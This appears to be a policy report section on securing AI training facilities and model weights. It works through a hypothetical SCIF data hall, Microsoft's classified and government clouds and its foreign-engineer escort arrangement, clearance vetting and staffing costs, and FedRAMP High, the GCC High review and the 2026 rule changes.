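This hall is hypothetical, and its figures are assumptions or arithmetic. A company wants to run 40,000 GPUs, drawing 100 MW in total, in about 560 racks. The hall measures 80 by 50 metres. Liquid cooling removes 80 MW of the heat, and air removes the other 20 MW. Thousands of optical fibres connect the racks, and vendors' technicians replace parts every day.

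The company could meet many of the requirements fairly easily. The hall has 260 metres of outer wall, and a hall of the same shape with four times the floor area would need only twice as much. The company can buy more locks, motion detectors and door sensors as the hall grows. It can also declare the hall a non-discussion area, which removes most of the soundproofing requirements, and provide a separate room for classified conversations.

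Most of the fibres are easy as well if the company puts the whole cluster inside one perimeter. The rules on cable entry then affect only the lines that leave the hall, perhaps a few dozen. If the company split the cluster between two SCIFs, thousands of fibres might run between them. It would have to encrypt their traffic or protect the cables along the whole route in a conduit system that meets a separate government standard.

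Liquid cooling reduces the duct area the hall needs. Water that warms by 10°C can remove 80 MW at a flow of about 1,900 litres a second, which eight supply pipes and eight return pipes, each about 35 centimetres across, could carry. If the company used outside air to remove the remaining 20 MW, it would need about 1,400 cubic metres of air a second, assuming the air warmed by 12°C. At a speed of 2.5 metres a second, that air would need roughly 550 square metres of intake openings and as much again for exhaust, all with bars or grilles. The company would do better to cool the air inside the hall with more chilled water.

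People and spare parts would cost more. If uncleared technicians made 40 90-minute visits a day, they would need 60 hours of escorting. With one escort per technician, the company would need about 11 full-time escorts to cover a seven-day week, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Each escort would need access to SCI and should know enough about the equipment to recognise sabotage. The specification requires this technical knowledge of people who escort telecommunications installers, and it would matter at least as much for work on GPU racks.

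Failed parts might be the larger expense. For copiers and similar office equipment, the rules require staff to erase temporary memory and destroy permanent storage. The officials who approve the computer system under ICD 503 might apply a similar rule to GPU boards, which contain small permanent memory chips. The manufacturer might then refuse a warranty claim because it could not examine the board. Losing five GPUs a day at $30,000 each would cost about $55 million a year.

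The makers of pumps and cooling units may also want to monitor them remotely. The company would have to declare every outside connection to its cooling and power controls and explain how it prevents malicious use, or give up remote monitoring.

The company has to make other decisions before the builders pour concrete. It needs enough land around the hall for stray signals to weaken before they reach anywhere a spy could collect them. Without that distance, the TEMPEST specialist may recommend shielding. If the walls were eight metres high, a complete shell would cover about 10,000 square metres, including the floor and ceiling. The floor shielding would probably have to go in before the slab or directly on top of it, and every pipe and cable would need treatment where it passed through the shell.

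The electrical supply raises a similar problem, because the Center recommends that power enter a SCIF at a single point. At 415 volts, a common supply voltage for server racks, 100 MW requires about 146,000 amps, too much for a few cables. At 13,800 volts it requires about 4,400 amps, which a modest bank of cables could carry through one opening. But the company would then have to put its transformers inside the perimeter, and the electricians who service them would need clearances or escorts.

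The company also has to decide whether to open the hall in stages. Before accreditation the hall contains no SCI, so uncleared crews can install racks under the construction plan. If half the hall is running, the company must put up barriers between the crews and that half. Several smaller SCIFs would avoid this, but they would bring back the problem of thousands of fibres running between them. The company might do best to finish and fill the whole hall before accreditation, even though this would leave expensive GPUs idle for a while.

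### Retrofitting an existing hall

A company that already owns a data centre would rather convert it than build another, and the specification covers renovation as well as new construction. An existing wall of brick, concrete or cinder block is acceptable if it is as strong as the standard design. Builders can add locks, alarms and bars without changing the structure. The ceiling may need more work, since it must meet the same standard as the walls and many data halls have light steel roofs.

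The building's history is harder to fix. An ordinary commercial hall has no construction security plan, and its owner may not know who ran the cables behind the walls. Even if a building already houses a special access programme, a particularly restricted class of secret work, the accrediting official reviews its construction records before accrediting it as a SCIF as well, and can refuse if they are incomplete. An official considering a commercial hall would have much less evidence to review, although a government team could sweep the hall for listening devices.

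When an agency extends an overseas SCIF into space it has not controlled at the Secret level, it must first carry out "maximum demolition" of the new area. The chapter on SCIFs inside the United States has no such requirement, presumably because the government thinks foreign spies have less opportunity to tamper with American buildings. A developer planning for SL5 cannot rely on that assumption, so it would have good reason to follow the overseas rule and strip the hall back to its structure.

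Even then, the company could keep its grid connection, generators and cooling plant, which may be worth more than the hall itself. It could not easily add land around the site or shielding beneath 560 working racks. If the building had other tenants, the company would also have to reroute any pipe or cable that crossed the SCIF to serve them, or get the accrediting official's approval for it.

The directive and the specification allow a company to retrofit a hall, but they give no costs or building times for a conversion, so they do not establish that it would be cheaper or faster than building a new one. The Center also warns that manufacturers of prefabricated rooms may wrongly claim that officials can accredit their products without modification. An AI developer should be equally cautious about a landlord's promise of a "SCIF-ready" hall and ask which accrediting official has seen the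 plans.

A cloud company could also put its racks in a SCIF that someone else already runs, as CoreWeave plans to do. That would spare it the construction work, but a SCIF built for offices or ordinary servers would rarely have the power and cooling for a large training cluster.

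## Microsoft's government clouds and the problem of cleared staff

Microsoft relies on US citizens with security clearances to run the equipment in its Secret and Top Secret regions. In its clouds for sensitive but unclassified military data, engineers abroad, including some in China, helped with maintenance for nearly a decade by giving commands to Americans with clearances, who entered them. Microsoft designed this arrangement to satisfy a rule about who may handle the data, but it gave much less protection than the rule was meant to provide.

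### Microsoft's classified regions

Azure Government Secret is the version of Microsoft's Azure cloud for Secret data. Its three regions are more than 500 miles apart, and Microsoft says that cleared US citizens operate them. The regions have DISA's provisional approval at IL6 and authorisation under ICD 503, and their buildings meet ICD 705.

The Top Secret regions opened in 2021. Microsoft had announced earlier that it had finished building them but was still working with the government on accreditation, so it paid for construction before it was allowed to hold Top Secret data there. By launch, Microsoft had ICD 503 authorisation, as well as ICD 705 accreditation for the buildings. The regions are air-gapped, and customers reach them through classified networks or private lines.

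Microsoft said it had designed the Top Secret regions to offer the same capabilities as its commercial cloud. At launch they fell far short of that, judging by the number of services (products, such as databases, that customers can rent separately).

| Cloud | Services | Share of the FedRAMP High count |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High | 137 | 100% |
| IL5 | 97 | 71% |
| Secret | 73 | 53% |
| Top Secret | More than 60 | At least 44% |

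The first two counts date from the earlier announcement and the last two from the launch. Microsoft was adding FedRAMP High services quickly in this period, so the real difference at launch was probably larger.

Isolation explains only part of the shortfall in services. The IL5 cloud has no air gap, yet it had 40 fewer services than FedRAMP High, presumably because the missing services needed further approval or military customers had not asked for them. The classified regions also narrowed the shortfall over time. When Microsoft announced its third Secret region, it had a little over 35 services there, about a third of the 101 at FedRAMP High. By the Top Secret launch, the share was about half. Much of the effect of isolation therefore seems to be a delay in making services available.

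An AI developer could manage with far fewer services than a government department. A training run mainly needs GPUs, storage, a fast network and software to distribute work among the machines. Azure Kubernetes Service, which was available when Azure Government Top Secret launched, distributes work this way for many kinds of software.

Microsoft also encourages customers to "build low and deploy high", which means writing software on an ordinary cloud and then moving it into a classified one. This saves money and lets more programmers contribute. But people without clearances may therefore have written much of the software that runs in a classified region, even though everyone who operates the region is cleared.

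### Why Microsoft used escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department systems. These systems were in the IL4 and IL5 clouds, where some of the data directly supports military operations. DISA confirmed that companies used escorts "in select unclassified environments". The reporting did not implicate the air-gapped regions.

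The department required anyone handling this data to be a US citizen, a US national or a permanent resident. Microsoft's engineers were spread across the world, with large operations in India, China and the European Union. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who discussed the rules with federal agencies, said defence officials had suggested hiring US citizens to maintain the federal cloud directly. He considered this unworkable because the extra labour would make moving to the cloud too expensive for the government. He told ProPublica that using escorts was "the path of least resistance".

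By a rough calculation, staffing the on-call work with qualified Americans might have cost Microsoft about $170 million a year. Each cloud service has its own engineers, and often only they know how to repair it. If each of the 137 FedRAMP High services needed five people to share on-call duty, Microsoft would need 685, at an assumed $250,000 each for pay and overheads. By comparison, Microsoft went on to win federal cloud business worth billions of dollars. Finding the people might have been harder than paying them. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the escort model, said it let the company "go to market faster".

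Crowley also argued that the rule was inconsistent. He once asked a FedRAMP official whether only US citizens had worked on the products that other companies, such as IBM, sold to the government, and the official could not be sure. Crowley saw no reason to treat the cloud differently. He had a point, since nearly all large software has international authors. But a company can test a finished product before releasing the same version to many customers, whereas an engineer repairing a live system can send a command that is meant for one customer and takes effect at once.

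A former employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy told ProPublica that they had opposed the idea as too risky, and that Crowley and Tom Keane, then head of Azure, dismissed the concerns. Crowley did not recall the discussion, and Keane did not respond to ProPublica. Microsoft began using escorts in about 2016, around the time it received FedRAMP authorisation for highly sensitive unclassified data.

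### How a command reached the military's cloud

According to ProPublica, the process worked as follows:

1. A Microsoft cloud product needed a repair or an update.
2. An engineer in China filed an online request, called a ticket, to take on the work.
3. An escort in the United States picked up the ticket, and the two met on Microsoft Teams.
4. The engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall or reading activity records to find a fault, and sent the commands.
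5. The escort copied them into the federal cloud, with limited inspection.

Many of the escorts worked for staffing companies. One company, Insight Global, had a team of about 50 that handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's engineers and developers in China, according to a team member who spoke anonymously. In a January 2025 advertisement, the company required a Secret clearance but described particular technical skills only as "highly preferred" or "nice to have". A later ProPublica podcast episode, *How Microsoft’s “Little Workaround” Created a Major Pentagon Threat*, reported that the advertised pay was $18 to $28 an hour. That is roughly $37,000 to $58,000 a year for full-time work. Many of the escorts had recently left the military and already had clearances.

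The anonymous escort said the team could not tell whether the commands were malicious. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, largely agreed, saying that if an engineer sent a script called "fix_servers.sh" that did something harmful, the escorts "would have no idea". But he thought the damage would be limited because the engineers could affect only certain systems. He saw escorts as mainly there to stop engineers from seeing passwords and customer data, and to provide "a recording and a witness".

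Microsoft said in its defence that its foreign engineers had no direct access to customer data or systems. It also said it trained the escorts and had other safeguards, including automated code reviews and an internal approval process called Lockbox, in which an employee in the United States reviewed requests. Insight Global said it checked candidates' technical abilities and trained those it hired. Nair said that audit logs, which record activity on a system, could alert Microsoft or the government to problems, and that the remaining risk was minimal.

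These safeguards may have been better than the escorts' accounts suggest. Microsoft would not explain how Lockbox worked, so outsiders cannot judge it, and no public evidence shows that anyone used the arrangement to attack the government. But an audit log is most useful after the event. The anonymous escort was sure that someone would eventually notice a malicious update, but had "no idea" whether that would happen before it caused damage. Late discovery helps much less when model weights are stolen, because an operator can remove malicious code from a server but cannot retrieve a file that a foreign government has already copied.

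### What the security plan left out

Microsoft maintained that it had told the government about the escorts, and in a sense it had. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that Microsoft submitted to the Defense Department in February 2025, which included several paragraphs on "Escorted Access". Microsoft wrote that a screened operator would escort "non-screened personnel" whenever they asked to enter its government cloud.

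The plan did not mention that the unscreened people included foreigners working abroad, or refer to Microsoft's operations in China. It also did not disclose that the escorts might be contractors from a staffing company. An official reading the plan could easily have imagined one Microsoft employee in America supervising another who was still waiting for a background check.

DISA reviewed and accepted the plan. Microsoft had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, the outside assessor it paid to examine its services, but not directly to federal officials. Kratos did not answer ProPublica's question about whether its assessors knew that the unscreened staff could include foreign workers.

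The government also missed a direct warning in 2024, when Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained to a Defense Department hotline. DISA's inspector general interviewed him and three other people connected with the company, then closed the case and referred the matter to DISA's management. When ProPublica asked about escorts in 2025, a DISA spokesman contacted more than three dozen colleagues and at first found nobody who had heard of the escorts.

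John Sherman, the department's former chief information officer, blamed the failure on "not asking the perfect question to the vendor". A buyer of secure computing could start by asking who writes each command, who can see the results, which company employs these people, and which country they work in.

### The rules since 2025

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department clouds within days of the first report. In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern to the company, an outside audit of the escort programme and an investigation into whether the China-based employees had compromised national security, according to ProPublica's *Pentagon Warns Microsoft* (2025). Microsoft also used engineers in India, the European Union and elsewhere for these clouds.

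The department did not immediately rule out using escorted foreign engineers. Its officials said the engineers might be "an acceptable risk", depending partly on their country, if they could only view systems and not operate them. This restriction was a minor one, because under the old arrangement the escorts had entered the commands and the engineers had not operated the systems either.

In September 2025 the department changed its rules for cloud providers. ProPublica reported that only people from "non-adversarial countries" could now work on the department's cloud systems, and that escorts had to be technically qualified in the system concerned. Providers also had to log the identities and countries of origin of the escort and the escorted engineer, the commands they ran, and the settings they changed. An investigator could then reconstruct a session if the log was complete and nobody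 in the session could alter it.

Congress put the ban into the annual defence policy law in December. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) describes a ban on access by citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other designated adversaries, even when an American supervises them. The department must also review its existing cloud contracts for violations. ProPublica reported that the law required Hegseth to brief the congressional defence committees by June 2026 and then annually for three years.

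DISA tightened the staffing rules again on 30 June 2026. In *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), the consultancy InfusionPoints interprets them as requiring a Tier 3 background investigation, the kind used for Secret clearances, for provider staff with access to systems at IL4, IL5 or IL6. Escorts may still accompany cleaners, delivery workers and others who need to enter the building. But anyone who runs commands, connects remotely or provides technical support must meet the requirements personally. On this reading, a company can no longer use an escort to make up for an engineer's missing investigation.

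The change will take time. InfusionPoints advises providers whose staff do not yet qualify to write a plan that lists the gaps with target dates, and to agree interim controls with the authorising official. It also complains that providers cannot control how long the government takes to investigate people.

The Pentagon has not disclosed the findings of its own investigation, and it told ProPublica in 2026 that it could not comment on whether it had found anything. The case is therefore evidence of an opportunity for spying, but it does not show that China spied.

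### What a clearance tests

A clearance is the government's finding that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a certain level. The employer must first show that the job requires one. The applicant then completes a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators check police, credit and employment records, and for a Top Secret clearance they also interview the applicant and people who know them. An official called an adjudicator weighs the results, especially anything a foreign intelligence service could use to pressure the applicant.

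A cleared person may see information at their clearance level only if they need it for their work. An agency must separately approve access to compartmented intelligence, sometimes after a polygraph test. Automated checks for events such as an arrest or a sudden debt continue for as long as the person has the clearance.

In recent years a Secret clearance has typically taken several months and a Top Secret one most of a year, though cases vary widely. The averages depend heavily on the backlog. Around 2018, when several hundred thousand cases were waiting, a Top Secret clearance commonly took more than a year. A company can avoid much of the delay by hiring people who already have clearances, which helps to explain why so many of Microsoft's escorts were former soldiers.

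Vetting does not catch everyone. Edward Snowden, who leaked large quantities of American secrets in 2013, and Jack Teixeira, who did so from 2022 to 2023, both held Top Secret clearances and had worked in computer support. Vetting files can also be stolen. At about the time Microsoft was developing its escort system, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese state stole personal information on more than 22 million people, most of them applicants for clearances. A foreign intelligence service could use such files to find people with debts or relatives abroad.

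None of this vetting tests technical knowledge, such as how a firewall works. A loyal escort can still paste in a harmful command without recognising it, and the engineer who would recognise it may have no clearance. Microsoft's arrangement put two people on every job but did not require either of them to have both a clearance and the technical knowledge.

Before Microsoft hired its first escort, NIST, the agency that publishes the SP 800-53 catalogue, had recommended that uncleared or foreign maintenance workers have escorts who were "fully cleared" and "technically qualified". The guidance concerned work on site, such as repairs in a restricted government office, where a knowledgeable escort can see which cabinet the technician opens and what they plug in. There is less to watch in a remote session, but the escort needs to understand more, because a single line of text can change thousands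 of machines.

Suppose an engineer is trying to restart a stalled training run and asks to copy the latest checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights, to another storage system. This could be a sensible precaution or the first step of a theft, and a log could record the request accurately without showing which. To tell the difference, the person approving it needs to know where the run normally keeps its checkpoints, who can read the new location and whether the fault justifies a copy.

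An air gap doesn't remove this problem, because an operator inside may still have to install a repair written by an engineer outside. The operator has more time to examine the repair than Microsoft's escorts had, and the engineer cannot see the system. But an operator who doesn't understand the repair has to trust the engineer who wrote it.

### Staffing a training site

Staffing one post day and night takes about five people. A year has 8,760 hours, and someone who works 40 hours a week for 44 weeks, after holidays, sickness and training, covers 1,760 of them. A two-person rule, which prevents anyone from carrying out a sensitive task alone, raises the number to about ten.

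The table applies this to the hypothetical 100 MW hall with 40,000 GPUs described earlier. The number of posts is an assumption, and a real operator might need more.

| Work | Posts at all hours | People per post | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding the gate, entrance and alarm desk | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Watching the network for intruders | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Administering the systems that control or store the weights | 3 | 10 | 30 |
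| Repairing servers and network equipment | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Running power and cooling | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Escorting outside technicians, 60 hours a day in total | n/a | n/a | 13 |
| Total | | | 113 |

At an assumed average of $200,000 each, these people would cost about $23 million a year. The GPUs alone would cost $1.2 billion at $30,000 apiece. Crowley's argument about expense is therefore much weaker for a training site than it was for Azure. A general cloud supports well over a hundred services for many agencies, whereas the training site has one main job and perhaps one customer.

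Finding administrators who can judge each other's commands would be harder. Three posts would not cover every speciality. If the work fell into ten fields, such as GPU drivers, storage and network switches, and the site wanted two experts in each at all hours, it would need 100 administrators instead of 30, raising the total to 183. The operator could reduce that number by putting some experts on call, but then the run might have to wait for them. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, an hour's halt across the cluster would waste $100,000, so the second administrator would be under pressure to approve a repair without reading it carefully.

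The operator would also have to recruit well in advance. If 15 per cent of the 113 staff left each year, it would need about 17 replacements a year. If clearances took nine months, roughly 13 recruits would be waiting for one at any time, and they could not work unsupervised until they were cleared. Opening the site would be harder, because the operator would need nearly all its staff at once.

A commercial developer without classified work can't send its staff through this process. It could hire people who already have clearances from other work, but those clearances would lapse without a classified job to justify them. Otherwise, it would have to do its own vetting, for which the draft SL5 standard proposes private tiers. A private employer can check references, finances and criminal records with the applicant's consent, but it has no access to intelligence files.

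The table also leaves out the developer's researchers, who write the training code and change it often. Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign citizens, who ordinarily could not get a clearance. A developer that admitted only cleared citizens would lose some of the people who best understand the model. It could keep the researchers outside and let them submit code for others to check and run, but the reviewers would need to understand the code nearly as well as the researchers do.

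## FedRAMP High and Microsoft's GCC High: what an authorisation proves

A company with no classified contracts cannot get clearances for its staff, but it can seek FedRAMP High, which does not require them. RAND includes FedRAMP High compliance in its SL4 benchmark, so a commercial training site aiming for that level would probably start with it. How much the authorisation proves depends on how closely the provider is examined before and after approval. The best public evidence on this comes from Microsoft's GCC High, a group of Office 365 services for sensitive government work. FedRAMP authorised GCC High in December 2024, although FedRAMP's own reviewers had reported a "lack of confidence" in assessing its security.

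### What High adds to Moderate

The certification rules of FedRAMP (2026) list 409 controls for the High baseline, 322 for Moderate and 155 for Low, counting "enhancements", which are extra or stricter requirements attached to a control. High contains everything in Moderate and adds 87 items.

The largest group of additions, 12 in all, covers backup sites and disaster recovery, which keep a service running but do little to stop theft. Another 11 concern audit logs. A few are directly relevant to weight theft. One, "Prevent Exfiltration", requires the provider to stop people from sending data out without permission and to test that protection. Others cover insider threats, developer screening and signs of equipment tampering.

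The High baseline also omits many SP 800-53 controls, including those for two-person approval of sensitive actions, limiting stray electromagnetic signals, and searching for hidden channels through which data could leak. A provider can therefore comply fully without a two-person rule for copying weights or any of the protection that TEMPEST measures give.

### From application to approval

GCC High went through what FedRAMP calls the agency path, which has four main steps:

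1. The provider draws a boundary around the service and writes a system security plan, describing how it meets each control inside that boundary.
2. It hires an independent assessor that FedRAMP recognises. The assessor examines the service and recommends whether to approve it.
3. A federal agency that wants the service reviews the results and, if it accepts the risk, signs a letter authorising its own use. This agency is the provider's sponsor.
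4. FedRAMP reviews the package and, if it approves, lists the service so that other agencies can reuse the work.

The current rules also require the assessor to have finished within the past three months and the provider itself to have checked the package within the past seven days. The provider must apply in its own name. FedRAMP used to accept applications from assessors, which caused confusion about who was responsible for the contents.

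The provider chooses and pays the assessor, much as a company pays its auditor. GSA told ProPublica that this creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet ethical and contractual expectations. FedRAMP can also discipline an assessor and eventually withdraw its recognition. But an assessor may still lose a client by writing a damaging report, and it may face no consequences for a problem it misses.

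Reusing earlier reviews saves agencies a lot of effort, but it also tempts each reviewer to rely on the previous one. Around 2020, the Government Accountability Office found that agencies' reviews were sometimes poor. According to ProPublica, FedRAMP had authorised many of the resulting packages despite missing details. FedRAMP then started to examine new packages more closely, at about the time GCC High arrived.

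### Monitoring after approval

Under the older rules, which most approved providers still follow, the provider scans its systems for known software flaws every month. It has 30 days to fix a serious flaw, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 days for a minor one. It lists unfixed flaws, with target dates, in a "plan of action and milestones" and sends its agency customers regular reports. Each year the assessor tests a core set of controls and some of the others, covering every control within about three years.

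FedRAMP's deadlines for fixing flaws protect better against ordinary criminals than against state hackers. A provider can take 30 days to fix a serious flaw after a scan finds it and still comply. A well-prepared intelligence agency may need only a few days to exploit the flaw, or may have known about it before the scanner's maker did.

FedRAMP now criticises its own system. In notices to providers, FedRAMP (2026) called the monthly scanning process "insufficient". According to *What's Changing in 2026*, FedRAMP dropped the plans of action because providers mostly used them to accept weaknesses for long periods. On its public marketplace, FedRAMP describes approval under the older rules as a "point-in-time assessment" based mainly on filed paperwork.

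Scans also detect only a narrow range of problems. A scanner can report that a server is running an old version of a program, but it usually won't find that data travels unencrypted between two fully updated servers. To find that, someone has to understand how the whole service fits together, and the review of GCC High stalled at this step.

### The diagrams that Microsoft did not supply

Melinda Rogers, then the Justice Department's deputy chief information officer, approved GCC High in early 2020, and the whole department was soon using it. Her decision put the product on FedRAMP's marketplace as "in process". Other agencies could adopt it while FedRAMP did its own review, which began that April.

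The reviewers quickly asked for data flow diagrams, which show each step that data takes between servers and where encryption protects it. Microsoft said drawing them for every service would be too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, the email service. After several months, Microsoft sent a white paper on its encryption strategy that did not show at which steps it encrypted and decrypted the data.

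This went on for more than three years. Former reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided such details. Microsoft's difficulty may have been partly genuine, because it had built its cloud services on decades-old software. Two people who helped build cloud services for federal customers said Microsoft's own engineers had struggled to map how its products worked. If so, the company would also have trouble checking its own encryption.

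FedRAMP had given Microsoft a template showing the level of detail it wanted in the drawings. But John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with FedRAMP, said something was always missing because the reviewers had never set a standard, and he called their requests a "rock fetching exercise". Microsoft says it provided "comprehensive documentation" throughout and found other ways to share the information.

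According to a former reviewer, the outside assessors also had doubts. Coalfire, which first assessed GCC High, and its replacement, Kratos, told FedRAMP privately in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the necessary information from Microsoft. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share in confidence any criticism they did not want to put in an official report.

Kratos disputes this account. It said it would never approve a product it could not fully examine, and that Microsoft had submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP required. FedRAMP thought Kratos should push Microsoft harder and put Kratos on a corrective action plan. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training. Microsoft said it knew of no private warnings. GSA said assessors should record problems as formal findings so that the provider can fix them.

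If the former reviewer is right, agencies that relied on the official assessment read a more favourable account than the assessors believed. An AI developer relying on the same kind of report would have no private channel for learning what the assessors actually thought.

### The email theft of 2023

In the summer of 2023, the government discovered that Chinese state hackers had broken into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had already authorised. The hackers stole emails from the commerce secretary, the ambassador to China and other senior officials.

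The hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge the tokens that show a user has signed in. Microsoft had created the key for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its software let the forged tokens open government mailboxes too. The State Department noticed the intrusion using detailed activity logs, for which Microsoft charged extra at the time.

An assessor could have checked every control on the government email service and still missed this weakness, because the key belonged to a different part of Microsoft. A training site could have the same problem. If a GPU cloud's approved site trusts a sign-in system that the company also runs for its ordinary customers, a thief may be able to begin an attack through that system.

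The theft changed the GCC High review. Chris DeRusha, the White House's chief information security officer, called Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director. Conrad concluded that the White House would support him if he held Microsoft to the same standard as everyone else. In October 2023 he ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start again if it still wanted approval. By then his staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with the company, but still did not have the diagrams. One reviewer told Justice officials that whenever the team managed to see inside a hidden part of the system, it had "uncovered an issue".

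### Why FedRAMP authorised it anyway

Microsoft and the Justice Department fought the decision. At a meeting that December, Bergin said FedRAMP should accept the findings of the Justice Department and the assessor, Kratos. Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, supported him. Bergin later told ProPublica that FedRAMP decides who the assessors are, so its dispute was with Kratos, not Microsoft.

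His point about procedure was reasonable, because a programme that recognises assessors and then rejects their conclusions leaves providers unsure whom they have to satisfy. But FedRAMP's review exists to catch what earlier reviewers missed, and it would have little purpose if it had to accept their work. Rogers also had an interest in the outcome because she had put her own department on GCC High. She joined Microsoft in 2025, and the company says the job was unrelated to her earlier decisions.

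Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review within about a month. A new team set the diagrams aside and tried to work from Microsoft's other evidence. It got through only two of the many services, Exchange Online and the meeting software Teams. The team found problems it considered fundamental in both the documents and the services, including in how Microsoft scanned for flaws and how quickly it fixed them. In its summary, the team reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

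FedRAMP nevertheless authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024. The reason given in the summary was that a refusal would affect several agencies already using the product. The team judged it "better value" to approve the product with conditions and keep watching it. In an attached report, FedRAMP listed the deficiencies, warned of unknown risks and told agencies to examine the package carefully.

Microsoft says it has met those conditions and never received the team's criticism. When ProPublica read the findings to Bergin, he called them "pretty damning". GSA did not answer questions about GCC High, but said FedRAMP had made significant reforms since the product arrived in 2020.

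The reviewers could not tell whether GCC High was secure. No public evidence shows that anyone has broken into it, and it may be safer than the old government data centres it replaced, as the Justice Department believed. But an agency that saw only the word "authorised" would have assumed that somebody had answered the main question about encryption, when nobody had. Justice later learned from ProPublica that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain GCC High as well.

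FedRAMP's early mistake was to let agencies use GCC High during the review. By 2024 the product had spread across the government and to defence contractors such as Boeing, so refusing it would have been expensive. The rules for SCIFs avoid this problem because nobody may bring compartmented intelligence into a building before an official accredits it. Reviewers of an AI training site would face similar pressure if a developer started a long run there before the review was finished, because stopping the run could cost more than fixing whatever they had found.

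The dispute also gives AI developers a way to test a cloud provider. A developer could ask for a diagram of every place its weights will go, including GPU memory, saved checkpoints, backups and failed disks awaiting destruction. The diagram should show whether the weights are encrypted at each place and who holds the key. A provider that needs years to produce this diagram probably cannot protect the weights.

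### The rules of June 2026

FedRAMP launched new rules on 24 June 2026. They replace the term "authorisation" with "certification", because many people wrongly believed that a FedRAMP authorisation meant the whole government had accepted the risk of using a service. They also replace the old levels with letters, partly because agencies must set their own systems' impact levels separately.

FedRAMP also now has two types of certification. The older type, Rev5, is named after Revision 5 of SP 800-53, which its control lists draw on. The newer type, 20x, replaces most of the written descriptions with "key security indicators", short statements of what a secure service does, such as restricting network traffic, logging changes and adopting passwordless sign-in methods. In Classes C and D, the provider must use software to test continually whether each statement is true of its service.

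| Class | Earlier name | Controls under Rev5 | Automated checks for each indicator under 20x |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready | No list | Optional |
| B | Low | 155 | At least one, recommended |
| C | Moderate | 322 | At least two, required |
| D | High | 409 | At least four, required |

Class A is a starting point for companies that have recently passed another assessment, such as SOC 2, a common private security audit.

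As a hypothetical example, a provider could run four checks for the indicator on network traffic. Its software could read the firewall settings every hour, compare them with an approved copy, attempt a connection that the firewall should block, and search the traffic records for any such connections that got through. The advantage over a written plan is that if an engineer opened the firewall by mistake, the provider could know the same day, whereas an assessor might not find out until the following year.

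FedRAMP has also replaced the security plan with a "security decision record", a machine-readable account of what the provider has actually done. A list of accepted weaknesses replaces the plan of action. FedRAMP still requires a yearly independent assessment for both types of certification.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, a law firm's summary, describes the new reporting duties. Providers must send a quarterly report covering incidents, accepted weaknesses and major changes, among other things. They previously had one hour to report any security incident, but the deadline now depends on the class of the service and the severity of the incident. It is 15 minutes for a moderate or worse incident in a Class D service, and one business day for a minor one in Class A or B.

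However, providers now have fewer incidents to report. They used to have to report any incident with the "potential" to affect the confidentiality or integrity of government data, but now it must have affected the data or be "likely" to. State hackers try to leave few traces, so a provider may have only a faint suspicion at first, and the new wording lets it reasonably keep quiet while it investigates.

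FedRAMP's rules on changes would matter a lot to a training site. A provider can make routine, recurring changes without telling anyone. If a change could introduce substantial new risks, the provider must notify FedRAMP and its agency customers 30 business days before starting, and again with final plans 10 business days before. Replacing failed GPUs would presumably count as routine. Connecting a new type of GPU or a second building might well not, in which case the operator would have to plan for a six-week wait.

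FedRAMP has loosened some requirements. It used to set many of the details that the controls leave open, but it now leaves most of them to providers, which it expects to compete on quality. Providers may therefore be able to choose, for instance, how often they test whether someone could smuggle data out. FedRAMP has also stopped assuming that all government data is sensitive enough to need encryption tested to the federal standard. Providers instead have to document where they use such encryption, and agencies decide whether that is enough.

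The changes take effect in stages. Providers must adopt new rules on finding and fixing flaws by 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. Most of the remaining rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027. FedRAMP will stop taking applications for new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, and existing ones will stay valid until at least the end of 2028. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* (2026), another law firm's summary, gives 1 February 2028 as the end of the last grace periods.

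### Who can apply for Class D

As of late November 2026, a new provider without a government sponsor could not obtain Class D. FedRAMP had opened 20x to new applicants only at Classes A, B and C (FedRAMP, 2026). It had also opened two temporary Rev5 routes that required no sponsor, for providers that had lost theirs or had already passed FedRAMP's earlier readiness review, but these cover only Classes B and C (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026).

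The 20x version of Class D does not exist yet. FedRAMP planned to develop it through a pilot in the first half of fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. FedRAMP's *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D* set out the original timetable in September, under which up to ten providers would apply in the first days of December and submit their final packages in March. Each would first need a full 20x Class C certification.

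The pilot has not begun. Lazarus Alliance's *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026) reported on 29 November that FedRAMP had postponed it to January 2027 and extended this phase to at least June. Lazarus Alliance sells compliance services, but FedRAMP's official change log (2026) also records an update to the plans on 16 November. FedRAMP expected to give new dates by mid-December. According to the log, FedRAMP published a post celebrating the first full 20x Class C certification only on 2 November, so few providers were likely to qualify by the original deadline.

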